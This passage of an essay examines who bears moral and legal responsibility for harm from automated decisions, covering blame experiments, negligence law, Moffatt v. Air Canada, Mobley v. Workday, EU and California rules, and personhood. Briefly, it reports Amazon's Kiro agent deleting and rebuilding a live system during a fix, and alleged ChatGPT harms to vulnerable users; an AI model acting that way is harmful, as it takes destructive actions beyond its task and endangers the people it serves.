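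These are correlations from a single questionnaire, and the respondents only imagined the conversations. Someone who likes chatbots may rate them highly on everything, so making a chatbot friendlier might not change how moral people think it is. The survey also did not ask about blame.

Dong and colleagues' results raise a doubt about what such scales measure. In their cliff experiment, the human driver scored 4.3 out of five for moral agency if he sacrificed himself and 2.7 if he saved himself by killing two pedestrians. Saving himself may be selfish, but it does not make him less able to tell right from wrong. Participants seem to have rated how good the driver was as well as whether he was a moral agent. High scores for a chatbot may likewise mean that people approve of its advice, not that they would hold it responsible for bad advice.

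### Whether blame follows control

The public assigns blame partly according to who had control. When only one of Awad's two drivers made a mistake, people blamed that driver, whether human or machine. Nguyen and colleagues found that the factors in Malle's model, including the capacity to prevent the harm, reliably predicted which people or companies in a case their jurors would consider more at fault.

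But it does so imperfectly. In Awad's second study, people gave the passenger of a fully autonomous car around 30 points out of 100, although the passenger could do nothing to prevent the accident. The passenger's choice to travel in the car may justify a little of this. It is harder to justify blaming a manufacturer less for the same mistake just because a human driver also made one, since the driver's failure does not make the car any safer.

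If people do not reliably blame whoever had control, investigators should find out who could have prevented a harm before considering whom the public wants to punish. Danaher worried that people who want retribution will find a scapegoat, and these experiments suggest the scapegoat will often be whoever was working beside the machine. Companies may also feel too little pressure to fix their products. Awad and colleagues suggest that governments may need to set safety standards for cars with shared control, because juries could let manufacturers off too lightly.

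Köbis and colleagues' results suggest a different remedy, making people say what they want when they delegate. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding designs that let people claim not to know how a machine will interpret their instructions. A hospital could require its managers to write down which patients a program may turn away, and why, before the program assigns any beds. That would not guarantee a good policy, but the managers would find it harder to say later that they had only asked for efficiency.

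It might also help to tell people more about how a decision was made. Someone who hears only that a doctor glanced at a list and left a dying man at the bottom will probably blame the doctor. Researchers could test how much this blame depends on the missing facts by telling half of their volunteers that management had removed the approval step and given the doctor nineteen other patients.

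## How the law assigns responsibility for automated decisions

The dead man's family can win compensation without showing that anyone at the hospital deserves blame. Courts hold people and companies liable on several grounds, and most of these grounds have weaker requirements than moral responsibility.

### Liability without moral fault

In law, a person is negligent if they owed someone a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused harm. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837, a farmer built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgement, but the court held him to the judgement of a prudent man. On Michael Zimmerman's view of ignorance, a farmer who sincerely saw nothing wrong in what he was doing may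 be free of blame, but he would still have to pay for the cottages.

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that reasonable care requires a precaution when its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. A doctor would have needed five hours over the winter to check the hospital's 30 files with missing results. If a doctor's time costs £100 an hour, *B* is £500, while *P* × *L* is an expected loss of about three lives. The managers would probably be negligent even if they never thought to study the program's mistakes, because a reasonable manager would have studied them.

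Under strict product liability, a manufacturer has to pay for injuries caused by a defective product, however careful the manufacturer was. Suppose one bottle in a million leaves a well-run factory with a crack and cuts a customer's hand. If the injury costs £10,000, paying for it adds a penny to the price of each bottle, but the customer might struggle to bear the whole loss alone.

If the night doctor was negligent, the hospital is vicariously liable, even if it chose and trained her well. But vicarious liability requires that somebody committed a wrong, and a program cannot be negligent. To make the hospital pay for the program's error, the family's lawyers would need to show that a person was careless or find some other legal ground.

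The law of agency is one possible basis for assigning responsibility. A legal agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, with both parties' consent and under the principal's control. (The term implies nothing about moral agency.) Principals are often liable for what their agents do, and agents can be liable themselves.

A court has to reach a result even when philosophers cannot, and dismissing the claim is itself a result, because it leaves the family to bear the loss. The court also answers a narrower question, which is whether the bottle factory should pay. Two people can agree that it should while disagreeing about whether it did anything wrong.

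### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot replied that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline ruled out such claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare within a week, but Air Canada refused the refund.

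The airline told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was simply part of the website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. (Two slips in his arithmetic cost Moffatt a further $20.)

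*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) attributes the argument about a separate legal entity to Air Canada, but the phrase was Rivers's own summary of a position the airline never explained. The case therefore does not show how a better-prepared version of the argument would fare. Other courts also need not follow it, because it is a small-claims decision.

Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but he did not identify a careless employee or specify what the airline should have done. He had no information about how the chatbot worked and didn't need any, because the airline would have been just as liable for a mistake on an ordinary web page. The ruling fits the instrument view but does not depend on it. Air Canada would almost certainly still have been liable if a human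 adviser, who is a moral agent, had given Moffatt the same answer.

### Whether a software supplier can be an employer's agent

Air Canada was using the chatbot to deal with its own customers, whereas *Mobley v. Workday* concerns a company that supplies software for other companies' decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and got none. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. American discrimination statutes define an "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.

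In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the case proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they support a plausible claim. Lin held that a supplier can be an employer's agent if the employer has handed over a traditional function such as rejecting applicants, whether software or a person carries it out. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving claims of disparate impact, which allege that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage regardless of intent.

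Lin used a hypothetical case to explain why the discrimination statutes should cover suppliers. A supplier knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers who buy it don't know this, so they do not intend to discriminate. If the statutes do not cover the supplier, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination, even though the supplier plainly intended it. Everyone would agree that the supplier is to blame, so the gap is only in the law.

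The agent in this theory is Workday, not its software, so the theory doesn't require a machine that can be held responsible. In *Algorithm as Agent* (2026), an essay defending Lin's approach, Chang also wants the company to be liable, although the title could suggest that the agent is the software.

It does need the employer to have control, which is a problem when employers cannot inspect how the software scores people. Chang replies that the *right* to control is enough, and that employers keep it because they can override a decision, switch off a feature or end the contract. That alone would make almost every supplier an agent, since a customer can cancel almost any subscription, so Chang adds a test of "decisional weight". A supplier of a searchable database has none, while one whose software rejects people before any human opens the file has a great deal. If the software only recommends,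 the weight depends on whether recruiters really consider the recommendation or just approve it. This is a sensible place to draw the line, because a recruiter who just approves recommendations is not really deciding, like the doctor with 28.8 seconds per case. But it makes a supplier's liability depend partly on how carefully its customers' staff work, which the supplier may not know.

Chang also points out that since October 2025, California's employment regulations have counted as an agent someone who performs an employer's traditional functions through an automated system. The agreement between Lin, the regulators and the plaintiffs' lawyers is not as strong a piece of evidence for the theory as Chang claims, because the regulators finished their text after Lin's order and the lawyers had good reason to plead a theory she had accepted.

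In 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over forty to bring an age discrimination claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 she rejected most of Workday's latest attempt to narrow the case. Workday told ITPro (*'The claims in the suit are false'*) that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control. The applicants now want to bring their other claims as a class. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they argue that Workday applied common screening logic across its customers, so a court can decide the claims for everyone at once.

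On 10 November, Workday asked Lin to refuse this and to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that no evidence shows the disputed features ever scored most of the 15,000. Workday adds that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is little evidence of whether the features cause rejections, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection have usually been rejected. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates at both groups of employers.

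Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. So far she has ruled that a supplier can be liable as an employer's agent. No court has found that Workday acted as an employer's agent or that its software discriminated against anyone.

### The rules in December 2026

Legislators can also decide in advance who will be liable. Four measures bear directly on automated decisions:

| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
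|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems | The Act is in force, but these duties have moved from August 2026 to 2027–2028 |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software | In force since 8 December 2024; member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026 |
| Proposed EU AI Liability Directive | Would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault led to harm by an AI system | The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 |
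| California's AB 316 | Bars the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously | In effect since 1 January 2026 |

Under the AI Act, a company that builds a high-risk system must design it so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, so the Act would probably cover the hospital's program. It does not set a minimum time for reviewing each case.

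The new dates come from a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Medsker and Virmani say it has pushed meaningful enforcement to 2027–2028. The Commission's proposal gave 2 December 2027 as the latest date for the rules to apply to uses such as hiring and triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Medsker and Virmani doubt that oversight duties will achieve much, because a company can use a required review to shift liability onto the reviewer. They describe an outage in December 2025, when Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a defect but instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, which was down for 13 hours. Amazon blamed "user error" because an engineer's permissions were too broad. That may well be accurate, but Amazon also had a rule requiring two people to approve such changes and had never extended it to AI agents, an omission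 the engineer could not have corrected alone.

The Product Liability Directive gives injured people a right to compensation, which the AI Act's oversight duties do not. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology is too complex for the claimant to prove a defect or a causal link, courts can presume it when the claimant shows that it is likely. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

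A manufacturer can generally escape even this liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The hospital's supplier could not use this defence for the rule about missing results, since a simple test would have exposed the defect. The defence might succeed if the program misjudged an infection that no one had ever seen.

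The EU's Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. Someone who loses a loan or a job because of a faulty score therefore cannot claim for that loss under the directive. The proposed AI Liability Directive might have helped them, because it would have let courts presume that the defendant's fault had led to the system's output, unless the defendant showed otherwise. It was not adopted, so claimants depend on the ordinary rules of each member state.

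Under California's AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This excludes a crude version of the argument for a responsibility gap, that defendants are not liable because the program made the decision. AB 316 does not create strict liability, because defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and Matthias's argument depends mainly on foreseeability. A developer can still argue, for example, that no reasonable developer would have expected what the program did.

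### Grading systems by risk of a gap

A system's risk can change after it goes on sale, for instance if it keeps learning. The three-factor Responsibility Index (RI3), proposed in 2025, would track such changes by grading systems on complexity, autonomy and predictability. It extends Moor's four levels of ethical agent, and each factor corresponds to a group of duties in the AI Act. Greater complexity calls for more risk management, greater autonomy for more human oversight, and lower predictability for better records and explanations. A weapon with high autonomy and low predictability would face the strictest controls.

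The index has one clear advantage over Moor's levels, which is that it accounts for changes in a program's autonomy. When the hospital's managers dropped the approval step, the program stayed at the same Moor level because its code had not changed. But its autonomy rose sharply, so under RI3 the change should have triggered a new review of human oversight.

Predictability is harder to grade. The developer had not noticed the rule about missing results, so would probably have called the program highly predictable. Unless someone else tests a system, its predictability score is least reliable when its makers know least about it. The proposal also leaves its thresholds to later research. Because it grades systems and not people, it can show that a gap is likely, but not whether the supplier or the hospital should pay.

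### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was dangerous, and that the chatbot has assisted mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. The state wants to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he chose which features went into production. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the grounds include negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices. The state seeks up to $10,000 for each violation.

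Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for young people, when it reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety*, the states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading claims, and some want OpenAI to delete data it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors.

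These claims are still allegations. A federal judge returned Florida's suit to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), but that ruling decided only which court should hear the case.

OpenAI answers that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It mentions parental controls and break reminders, and says it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Florida's attorney general had earlier opened a criminal investigation into the company over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The suspect had allegedly used ChatGPT beforehand. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT was "not responsible for this terrible crime" and called it a general-purpose tool, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to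 stop OpenAI model development*.

The states are suing OpenAI, the company that made ChatGPT. OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT is a tool is a reasonable answer to anyone who blames the chatbot itself, but a toolmaker can be liable for a defective tool or for false claims about it. OpenAI's stronger argument is that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT legitimately, because whether a design is unreasonably dangerous depends on how much worse a safer one would be for its other users.

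The consumer protection claims are probably easier to win than the claims about deaths. To show that OpenAI misled the public, a state can compare what the company said about safety with what it knew, without proving that a conversation caused a suicide or a shooting. Florida's negligence claim does depend on causation, which is harder to prove because a gunman's own decision comes between the chatbot's answers and the deaths. If the states win only on deception, OpenAI's responsibility for what ChatGPT tells people will still be largely undecided.

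### Legal personhood for AI

A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons, and New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. So a legal person need not be a moral agent, and Himma's and Véliz's arguments against moral agency in machines do not show that an AI should be denied legal personhood.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing any damage they cause. The proposal is attractive because a victim would have one obvious defendant. The man's family could sue the program and collect from a fund in its name, without working out how much the developer, the managers and the doctor had each contributed to the harm.

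But somebody has to provide the fund. Suppose the supplier registers its program as a legal person and gives it £50,000, and the program then causes £2 million of harm. If the program alone is liable, the victims recover 2.5% of their losses and the supplier keeps its profits. Joanna Bryson has warned that treating machines as persons would let their makers shift responsibility onto them. Companies create a similar risk, because shareholders normally lose only what they invested. But a company has directors whom a court can question and sometimes punish, and its managers usually want to keep it solvent. If a program's maker can copy it and register the copy under a new name, nobody has much reason to keep the original solvent.

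Legislators could require the fund to be large enough, or make the supplier pay any shortfall. Either rule would protect victims without making the program a legal person. Many countries already require car insurance, and the insurer pays the victim without the car being a defendant.

The Parliament dropped the idea in 2020, when it said that AI systems did not need legal personality. Some American states have gone further. Idaho barred legal personhood for AI in 2022 and Utah did so in 2024, and both also barred it for animals and inanimate objects. There may be a way round such bans. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argues that under some American company statutes, a person could set up a limited liability company, bind it by contract to follow an AI's decisions and then leave, so that the AI controlled a legal person without being one. Other lawyers dispute this, partly because many of those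 statutes dissolve a company that has no members. If it worked, a victim would face a company with no human owner and perhaps very little money, as critics of electronic persons feared.
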